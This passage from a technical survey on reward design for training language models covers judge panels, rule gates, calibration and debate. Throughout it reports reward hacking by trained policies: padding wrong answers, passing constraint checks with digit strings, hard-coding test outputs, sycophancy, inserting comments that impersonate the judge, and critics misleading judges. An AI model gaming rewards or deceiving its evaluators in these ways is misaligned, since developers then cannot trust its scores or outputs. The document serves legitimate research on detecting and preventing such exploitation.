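A developer can estimate the effective number from labelled responses before adding judges. The responses should be the policy's answers to training prompts, because the judges' errors may be correlated differently on a public benchmark. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled items. But Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, whereas a judge that is 98% accurate makes about six errors in 300. Correlations calculated from so few errors are mostly noise, so a panel of accurate judges requires more labels or a sample weighted towards difficult prompts.

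The same labels show whether the panel is more accurate than its best member, which it often isn't. They also show how often the judges are wrong when they all agree. The responses they unanimously get wrong are worth reading, because the policy is likely to exploit whatever those responses have in common. As with a single judge, the measurement needs repeating on later checkpoints, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that training can lead the policy to errors that all the judges share.

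The labels also help to estimate how much a new judge would add. For the four judges with $\rho=0.6$, adding a fifth whose errors have the same correlation with the others' raises the effective number from 1.43 to 1.47. If the fifth judge's correlation with the others is only 0.2, the effective number rises to 1.81, which is more than any number of judges correlated at 0.6 could reach. Language-model judges that different are rare. The lowest correlation among the 36 pairs in Kohli's panel was 0.16, but the average was more than twice as high. Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it.

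## Mixing judges with other kinds of checks

Language-model judges whose errors rarely coincide are hard to find, but a program that compares final answers makes errors for different reasons. It ignores the explanation, so padding, a confident tone or an invented check of the result can't affect its grading. It errs mostly by rejecting correct answers written in a format it can't parse.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared the two kinds of scorer on 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard for a program to match. The best of three answer-checking programs accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, accepted 91.7% of the correct responses at a lenient threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. At a stricter threshold, it accepted only 62.4% of the correct responses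 and still accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones. The program was safer, but it rejected nearly a third of the correct responses and couldn't rank the ones it accepted.

### Weights, gates and constraints

Let $v$ be the verdict of a rule-based check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let $s$ be the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1. A *weighted sum* and a *gate* combine them as

$$R_{\text{sum}}=w\,v+(1-w)\,s\qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}}=v\,s$$

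where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Under the gate, the judge's score counts only if the response passes the check. A *constraint* instead maximises the judge's average score while requiring a minimum pass rate $c$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[s]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[v]\ge c$$

The usual way to enforce the constraint is to train on $s+\lambda v$, raising $\lambda$ while the pass rate is below $c$ and lowering it towards zero while the rate is above $c$.

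In the four-response example used to introduce GRPO, the judge gave a short correct solution 0.5 on this scale, a padded wrong answer 0.9 and two other responses 0.4 each. Suppose those two are also wrong, so only the short solution passes. The table shows each response's centred advantage.

| Reward | Short correct solution | Padded wrong answer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | -0.05 | +0.35 | -0.15 |
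| Weighted sum, $w=0.2$ | +0.11 | +0.23 | -0.17 |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.5$ | +0.35 | +0.05 | -0.20 |
| Gate | +0.375 | -0.125 | -0.125 |
| Constraint, $\lambda=2$ | +1.45 | -0.15 | -0.65 |

In the weighted sum, the correct solution scores highest once $w$ exceeds 0.29. But training still reinforces the padded answer until $w$ exceeds 0.58, because until then it scores above the group's average. The constraint has equivalent thresholds at $\lambda=0.4$ and $\lambda=1.4$, and training adjusts $\lambda$ automatically. However, a floor on the average pass rate still allows some exploitation. If the floor is 90% and the policy passes 95% of the time, $\lambda$ drifts to zero and the padded answer receives its full judge score again.

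The gate gives the padded wrong answer zero reward, however highly the judge scores it. The judge still ranks the responses that pass, so a padded correct answer can score higher than a short correct one. A correct answer also gets zero if the check wrongly rejects it because of an unusual format.

On hard prompts, where every response fails the check, the weighted sum reduces to $(1-w)s$, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor $1-w$. If the short solution had also been wrong, the padded answer would have received an advantage of +1.70, the same as under the judge alone, even with $w=0.99$. The constraint has the same problem at any $\lambda$. The gate instead gives all four responses zero and produces no update.

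Rewards on different scales make $w$ harder to choose. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge on several rewards, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, equal weights would then give the correct solution an advantage of +1.49 and the padded wrong answer +1.12, before a final rescaling over the batch. Without the separate normalisation, the advantages were +0.35 and +0.05. Normalising each reward puts them on a common scale, but here it also gives the judge's mistake more influence.

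### Confining a reward model's scores to bands

Tao and colleagues let the check decide which responses rank higher and use the reward model only for differences among passes and among failures. Their method, HERO, computes

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if } v=0\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if } v=1\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-\min s}{\max s-\min s+\epsilon}$$

where $s$ is now the reward model's score, and the minimum and maximum cover only the responses to the same prompt with the same verdict. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, every failing response gets between -0.05 and 0.05 and every passing response between 0.95 and 1.05. The padded wrong answer would get 0.05 and the correct solution 0.95.

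The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks that a program can mark and on two that GPT-4o marked by comparing responses with reference answers.

| Source of the reward | Program-marked benchmarks | GPT-4o-marked benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Program alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
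| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

A weighted sum of the same two scorers barely improved on the program alone. The best of the three weightings reached 58.7% on the program-marked benchmarks. On one of the other two benchmarks, it reached 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the program alone and 73.2% for HERO.

HERO still depends on a usable rule. Its lead over the reward model alone shrank to 1.7 and 2.8 points when the training problems had answers that the checking program often couldn't match. Such problems also made the reward model easier to exploit. In a run on them with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. Accuracy did not collapse when the same reward model was used on easily checked problems.

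Most of HERO's benefit came from the finer scores for failing responses, but these are also its weak point. The failing response that the reward model scores highest gets the top of the lower band. If every response in the group fails and training divides by the standard deviation, the narrow band offers no protection, and the padded answer's advantage is again +1.70. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, it is only +0.07. Developers who use bands should therefore leave out the division, at least when every response in a group fails.

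### When the policy exploits the rule

A policy can exploit a rule, not just a judge, if the rule covers only part of the task. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Asked for an explanation under that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. The researchers then trained five model configurations on the results of these checks alone. On IFBench, a benchmark of such prompts, the share of prompts where the models met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of their responses' quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

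A language-model judge can supply the missing measure of quality. Yoon and colleagues tested a gated bonus,

$$R=r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_{\text{ver}}>0\;\text{and}\;s>\tau\right]$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is the judge's average score on the training data. Fooling the judge earns at most 0.1. But if all the responses in a group satisfy the same number of constraints, that 0.1 alone decides which ones training reinforces.

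Their own method, CALIF, replaces the judge with a test of likelihood. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that a frozen reference model assigns to the response when it sees the request without the constraints. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without, and the log-probabilities of those two answers set a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. The reward is

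$$R_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \ell<\ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

A string of digits is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so it should fall below $\ell_0$ and earn no bonus. The upper bound is needed because likelihood is also a proxy. Directly rewarding likelihood led a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to write long, repetitive responses. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

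The next table compares CALIF with the judge bonus on IFBench. One judge was the policy's own starting model, and the other was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: prompts with constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: prompts with constraints met | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
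| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Policies trained with CALIF met the constraints on more prompts, while those trained with the larger judge got better ratings for their responses. With three other benchmarks included, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol used for the final ratings. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through a model that training already keeps in memory. It assumes that the reference model answers plain requests well, and it doesn't reward a better answer that is more predictable than the reference model's own.

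### An early system with several judges as constraints

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta on five types of task, with separate reward models and constraints for different tasks. In maths, the final answer had to be correct. In harmless conversations, the response couldn't be a refusal. They chose these constraints because learned reward models sometimes gave high scores to wrong answers and refusals. Scripts and language-model classifiers checked whether each response complied.

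The formal constraint required every response to pass every check. The algorithm sorted responses into those that passed every check and those that failed at least one, rather than tuning $\lambda$. It then raised the probability of high-scoring responses that had passed, and two of its three versions also lowered the probability of low-scoring failures. The padded wrong answer would be sorted with the failures whatever its score. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reuses the method but requires only that the probability of passing be above zero, which is true of almost any policy, so the method's strictness comes more from the sorting step than from the written constraint.

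With ordinary PPO, scores on two coding benchmarks dropped sharply late in training, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The constrained versions kept improving, but they also used different optimisers and separate settings for each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges.

Requiring every judge to approve a response causes more good responses to be rejected. If five judges each wrongly reject 5% of good responses independently, together they reject 23%. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, also notes that the additional judges and reward models need extra computation.

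### Multiplying the reward by a detector's confidence

Without a rule, a developer can train a detector to recognise exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did this for learned reward models. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker learns to raise the reward model's score while evading a small classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use PPO to train a new policy on

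$$R=r\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward.

Among high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With those values and $\gamma=2$, the reward for the padded wrong answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.04, while the reward for the correct solution would fall only from 0.5 to 0.40.

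The results for Llama-3.1-8B cover three exploits. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Measure | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with reward model ensemble | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
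| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did far better than averaging several similar reward models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But code gaming was still nearly five times as common as it was before PPO.

If the Auditor misclassifies the padded answer as genuine and scores it 0.89, the reward is 0.71, well above the correct solution's 0.40. If it misclassifies the correct solution as an exploit, that solution's reward drops to 0.02. In tests on the three exploits, its average error rates were between 4.4% and 8.6%, but it had trained on exploits of those kinds. A policy under training can move towards responses that the Auditor fails to flag, and the frozen Auditor can't adapt.

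Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate evader can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. That is plausible for exploits that the Hacker found, but their transfer tests suggest less protection against others. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, ranked a genuine response above an exploit about 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. When only the training or only the test involved code gaming, the figure was 55% to 62%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

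A larger $\gamma$ doesn't solve this, because values above 2 or 3 mostly suppress genuine responses. The formula also requires non-negative rewards. Multiplying a score of -2 by 0.2 raises it to -0.4, so detecting an exploit would increase its reward. If the people who supplied the preferences liked padding, the Auditor's examples of genuine responses also contain it.

### Letting a second model argue against the answer

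Debate training keeps a single judge but shows it an opposing argument. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the same policy wrote a solution as "Alice" and a critique as "Bob". The judge read both and cast eight votes on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share $r$ of votes in her favour, and Bob's was $1-r$. Bob therefore gained by pointing out the wrong step in a padded answer before the judge accepted it. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first response, so the critiques add no computation at deployment.

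The researchers compared this protocol with Alice alone and with training on exact answer checks, which sets an approximate upper limit. They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the true ones, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With Alice alone, this correlation fell along with her accuracy. With debate, the reward rose less, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

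Peak accuracy was 72.6% with Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with answer checks, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from pooling three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings. The researchers say their statistics overstate its certainty. Debate's stability matters more, because a developer without answer checks wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run.

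When trained alone, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her responses 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She stopped doing this under debate, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than the baseline did, so using relative scoring to avoid saturation may make exploitation worse.

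Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote long critiques and won nearly every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may also have cut off useful explanations. Even with a limit, Bob quibbled over wording and rarely conceded late in training, although his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Critics not trained alongside Alice gave no improvement over the baseline. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

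A rebuttal from Alice added nothing with the normal judge, but it helped a weakened judge that was not allowed to reason step by step and had to keep its verdicts under 50 words. Debate with a rebuttal made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without one.

A developer can test in advance whether a critic is likely to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of them. In three pairs, the critic cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed its rate of false rejections. In the other two, it had no effect. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few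 to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to measure on a few hundred labelled responses.

### Choosing by what each scheme needs

| Scheme | What it needs | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A rule and a tuned weight | Almost none |
| Gate | A rule that covers the main requirement | None, and failing responses need no judge |
| Constraint | Reliable checks and a chosen floor | A call for each language-model check |
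| Bands (HERO) | A rule and two band widths | One reward model pass per response |
| Likelihood bonus (CALIF) | A rule and a reference model that already answers well | At most one extra pass per response |
| Detector | Access to the reward model's activations, and exploits like those to come | An adversarial training stage |
| Debate | A critic better than the judge, and a word limit | A critique per debate and slower training |

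When a reliable rule exists, the gate is the natural starting point because it has no weight to tune. If the rule checks only part of the task, a capped bonus from a judge or from CALIF can reward the rest. Summaries of long documents usually have no such rule, so the remaining options are the detector and debate. The detector needs the judge's activations, so it can't be used when the judge's interface hides them. Debate doesn't need them, but Kenton and colleagues tested it only on maths, where a critic can point to a definite error. On subjective tasks, they expect the judge to be worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

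## Calibrating a judge with a small set of verified labels

When no rule can check a task, a developer can still get trusted verdicts on a small sample of responses. An expert who needs five minutes per response can label 100 in about eight hours. The labels show how often a response with a given score is correct, which can't be determined from the judge's scores alone. They also give the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. If the labels are answer keys for prompts, they can help the developer decide which of the policy's answers to trust on prompts without a key.

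### From raw scores to probabilities

Calibration replaces a judge's score with an estimate of the probability that the response is correct. It takes five steps:

1. Sample responses at random from the current policy on training prompts, and score them with the judge under the settings used in training.
2. Obtain a verified label for each response.
3. Group the responses by score and compute the share that is correct in each group.
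4. Fit a smooth curve to the scores and labels.
5. Check the curve on labelled responses left out of the fit, then freeze it for training.

A common choice of curve, known as Platt scaling, has two parameters:

$$\hat p=\sigma\left(a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right)$$

where $s$ is the raw score between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them. The table shows an invented example with 200 labelled responses, 80 of them correct. Fitting the curve to the midpoints of the score bands gives $a\approx0.88$ and $b\approx-0.85$.

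| Raw score | Responses | Correct | Observed accuracy | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 47% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 44 | 73% | 75% |

This judge is overconfident, since a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 75% chance of being correct. The observed accuracy in the top band has a margin of error of about 11 points. The curve is more stable than the separate bands because all 200 labels contribute to its two parameters.

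Calibration doesn't change the order of the responses. In the running example, the padded wrong answer scored 0.9 and the short correct solution 0.5. The curve turns these into 0.75 and 0.30, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.40 to 0.45. The padded answer gets 0.75 because that is the average accuracy of all responses that scored 0.9, most of which were correct. A developer could add length as a third term, since labels can separate length from quality. This works only for biases the developer thinks to include.

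The main benefit of calibration is that it puts scores on a common scale, which makes it meaningful to average probabilities from different judges or to compare a probability of 0.7 with an exact check that returns 0 or 1. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so larger differences between calibrated scores also produce larger updates.

### Training on calibrated scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge's calibrated probabilities as the only reward. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by training a new output layer. The judge reads a problem and a response, without a reference answer, and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers averaged these probabilities over both orders of the two options, then fitted the two parameters of a Platt calibration curve on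 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They then kept the judge and the curve fixed.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. In one comparison run, the same underlying Qwen model acted as an ordinary judge, and they calibrated its probabilities for the two option letters using the same procedure.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 accuracy |
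|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI judge, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the FuturixAI judge raised accuracy by 4.65 points, and training with the answer key raised it by 4.75. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -1.75 to +1.50 points. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of judge exploitation.

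The result shows that a good judge can replace an answer key on these problems, but it doesn't show that calibration was responsible. Both judges were calibrated, and no run used raw scores. The fitted $a$ was 1.04 for the FuturixAI judge, so calibration did little more than shift its scores. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges was within the noise. Each reward was used in only one training run, and the judge was far larger than the policy.

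Agnihotri and Kapoor base their claim that about a hundred labels are enough on tests with fixed sets of responses, not on the training runs. Those tests suggest that more labels of the same kind add little. Retraining the judge's output layer on 1,600 labels reduced the mean squared error of its probabilities only from 0.179 to 0.178. New labels helped more when the task changed. Among answers with raw scores above 0.9, 87% were correct in maths but only 74% in programming. Refitting the curve on 100 programming labels cut the average gap between predicted and observed accuracy from 14.2 to 9.0 points.

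The method did worse when trained only on hard problems. The researchers selected 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts and trained on them for 50 steps. They also gave partial credit for the share of a solution that came before its first error, as estimated by the judge. MATH500 accuracy rose by 1.9 points to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, giving an average probability of correctness of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

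A change in the base rate explains part of this. In the calibration sample, 36% of the answers were correct. If correct and wrong answers each kept the same distribution of scores, the odds of being correct should shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}\approx0.36$$

so a calibrated probability of 0.50 should become 0.27. Lowering $b$ by about 1.0 makes this correction for every score and requires only an estimate of the new base rate. However, wrong answers to hard problems may also look more convincing, which would change the distribution of scores as well. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the curve on about a hundred labelled hard answers, a fix that they had not yet tested.

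### Correcting for known error rates

Labels can also correct a judge that only accepts or rejects. Suppose the judge in the invented example accepts every response that scores at least 0.6. It accepts 36 of the 120 wrong responses and rejects 16 of the 80 correct ones. The false-acceptance rate $\rho^+$ is therefore 0.30 and the false-rejection rate $\rho^-$ is 0.20, with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.09.

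Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a corrected reward from these rates. They start from the formula for random errors, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$, where $\tilde r$ is the judge's verdict and $r^*$ the correct one. Subtracting $\rho^+$ and dividing by the factor in front of $r^*$ gives

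$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With the example's rates, the denominator is 0.5, so an accepted response receives 1.4 and a rejected one receives -0.6. On average, a correct response then receives $0.8\times1.4-0.2\times0.6=1$ and a wrong one receives $0.3\times1.4-0.7\times0.6=0$, the same as with a perfect check.

Cai and colleagues apply this correction after GRPO normalises rewards within each group, as a weight on each response's update. Applying the formula to the rewards before normalisation would have no effect, because normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling that all rewards in the group share.

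Even there, the correction has limited benefits. Random errors mainly weaken the training signal, here by half. The correction restores its full strength, which matters mainly when a KL penalty competes with the reward, because halving the reward has the same effect on the objective as doubling the penalty's weight. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise, and performance in Cai and colleagues' tests fell when they overestimated the error rates.

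Their second method, the forward correction, avoids the division. It gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, which are +0.2 and -0.8 in this example. On average, a correct response receives zero and a wrong one receives -0.5, so training works by suppressing wrong responses. The method needs only the false-rejection rate.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a program that checks maths answers. A small language model re-examined a random sample of the answers that the program had rejected, which gave a running estimate of $\rho^-$. For four policies, the correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected program. The estimate could contain the small model's errors, which verified labels would avoid. Gupta and Joshi cite a related correction for learned reward models that estimated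 its error rates from a labelled sample and gained up to 6.7 points in maths.

In a separate test with artificial errors, the forward correction performed about equally well with any estimate of $\rho^-$ from 0.1 to 0.3 when the true rate was 0.2. This is reassuring for a developer with few labels, but it also suggests that some of the gain may come from weighting rejections more heavily rather than from knowing the rate.

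### When the policy seeks out the errors

The correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Suppose instead that it accepts padded wrong answers 90% of the time and other wrong answers 27% of the time. If 5% of the wrong responses are padded at first, the overall false-acceptance rate is still 30%, so the rate estimated from the labelled sample does not show the difference. After the correction, a padded wrong answer receives an average reward of $(0.9-0.3)/0.5=1.2$, more than the 1.0 for a correct one.

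Training then makes padded answers more common. Once they make up 60% of the wrong responses, the false-acceptance rate is about 65%. With the old rates, the average wrong response receives a reward of 0.7 instead of zero. Re-estimating the rates strengthens the incentive to pad, because the denominator falls to 0.15. A padded answer then receives about 1.7, while a correct answer still receives 1.0. Both rates are averages over many responses, so the formula can't use them to identify which accepted responses are padded.

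A judge's error rates can change this much even without exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, though neither model was being trained against the judge.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the response. They rejected correct answers 5% of the time in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted wrong answers 20% of the time in every format. Average accuracy was 17.6% without a correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. But only the false rejections depended on the format, and a policy can avoid those by changing format. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a policy can exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong reference answers repeated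 the model's own mistakes.

### How much random error training can absorb

If a judge's errors are random, a developer may not need to correct for them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using unit tests as the reward. Each time a prompt came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every test result for all responses to it. At reversal rates of up to 20%, the average validation reward stayed within one point of the reward from training with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The intervals are wide, however, and the one at 20% is consistent with a loss of 2.9 points.

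Reversing whole groups did less harm than reversing individual responses. Reversing 10% of groups lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing all results for 10% of individual responses lowered it to 0.864. Reversing a group turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so at a reversal rate $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$. At a rate of 20%, the policy still receives 60% of the correct signal on average.

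Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a validation reward of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so a low false-rejection rate did not prevent this decline. The researchers trained only once with each judge and don't claim to have identified what the policy exploited.

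The title's claim therefore holds for errors the policy cannot exploit, which are also the errors the correction formulas handle. For a language-model judge, it is more useful to calculate error rates separately by length, format and difficulty. If the judge accepts 10% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones, the developer should fix or replace it before training, because no single correction can fix both error rates.

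### Deciding which self-generated labels to trust

*Semi-supervised* training uses labelled and unlabelled prompts together. On a labelled prompt, a program compares each response with the answer key. On an unlabelled prompt, the policy's most common answer serves as the key. The main methods here use no language-model judge, but they can also reward confident mistakes.

Majority answers can provide a useful reward even when they are often wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tended to differ from one another, so most didn't match the wrong majority and correctly received no reward. This protection disappears as the policy settles on one answer. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

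*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled prompts to choose which majority answers to trust. After every pass through the data, it records the share of each prompt's responses that match the key, if the prompt is labelled, or the majority answer, if it is not. It then compares each unlabelled prompt's record with the average record of the trusted prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two records have the same shape. Training begins on labelled prompts alone and later adds the unlabelled ones with the most similar records.

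If the trusted prompts average 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three passes, an unlabelled prompt with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has a similarity of 1, and one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 has a similarity of 0.70. High similarity can mislead, because a policy converging steadily on a wrong answer can also produce 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Still, similarity correlated with accuracy in the experiments, and using the most similar 30% of unlabelled prompts gave the best results.

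The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

| Labelled prompts | Unlabelled prompts | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Untrained policy | 19.0% |
| 0 | 45,000 | Best method without labels | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Labels only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Majority answers, no selection | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6% |
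| 4,000 | 0 | Labels only | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | Labels only | 45.5% |

Adding unlabelled prompts without selecting among them was no better than using the labels alone. With selection, TraPO used 4,000 labels and matched the average score from training on 45,000, although it scored lower on two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC.

Most of the improvement over the untrained policy didn't depend on labels, since training without them reached 38.3%. Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which random rewards raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The small differences between the trained policies are therefore more informative than the large gain over the untrained one. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

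Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, argue that TraPO discards too much. By their count, it used only about 12.3% of the unlabelled prompts with reliable majority answers, because progress on a single prompt often fluctuates even when the answer is right. GeoMin looks at the policy's internal activations instead. It takes the activation vector at the last token of each labelled response and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then fits one distribution of directions to correct responses and another to wrong ones. Each has the density

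$$f(z\mid\mu_c,\kappa_c)=C(\kappa_c)\,e^{\kappa_c\,\mu_c\cdot z}$$

where $z$ is the scaled vector, $\mu_c$ is the mean direction for class $c$ (correct or wrong), $\kappa_c$ measures how tightly the directions cluster and $C$ is a normalising factor. For an unlabelled prompt, the method checks whether responses with the majority answer resemble the correct class and the others the wrong class. It keeps the prompt if the combined score probably belongs to the higher of two clusters. The policy's activations change during training, so GeoMin updates the distributions at every step from labelled responses.

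With labels for 10% of the prompts, GeoMin beat the strongest baseline by 4.1 points in maths with Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhu and colleagues also report that it outperformed training on a fully labelled set. Its selection of reliable prompts had an F1 score of 89.0%, which combines the share of selected prompts that were reliable with the share of reliable prompts that were selected. GeoMin needs the policy's activations, which a developer training the policy already has. It also assumes that the activations for correct and wrong reasoning point in different directions on unlabelled prompts too, which is less certain if those prompts come from another subject.

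*Active label acquisition* chooses which prompts to label instead of drawing them at random. It might choose prompts where the policy's votes are evenly split, because a verified label there can change many rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted them, but not when they chose them at random. However, targeted prompts don't represent the rest. If a judge errs on 40% of the doubtful cases and 5% of all cases, labels on the doubtful cases alone would make its error rate look eight times higher than it is. A developer who also wants to calibrate the judge should therefore set aside a random sample, or weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

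### Training on the labels directly

A developer could ignore the judge and train directly on the verified labels. This makes sense when each label is an answer key, because one key can score every response the policy writes to that prompt. In experiments with TraPO that started from 1,000 labels, adding 3,000 unlabelled prompts raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, while adding 3,000 more labels raised it by 3.7. Starting from 4,000 labels, adding 12,000 unlabelled prompts raised it by 2.5 points. Buying more answer keys is simpler and slightly better if they are cheap, but the extra half point doesn't justify 3,000 hours of work if each key takes a specialist an hour.

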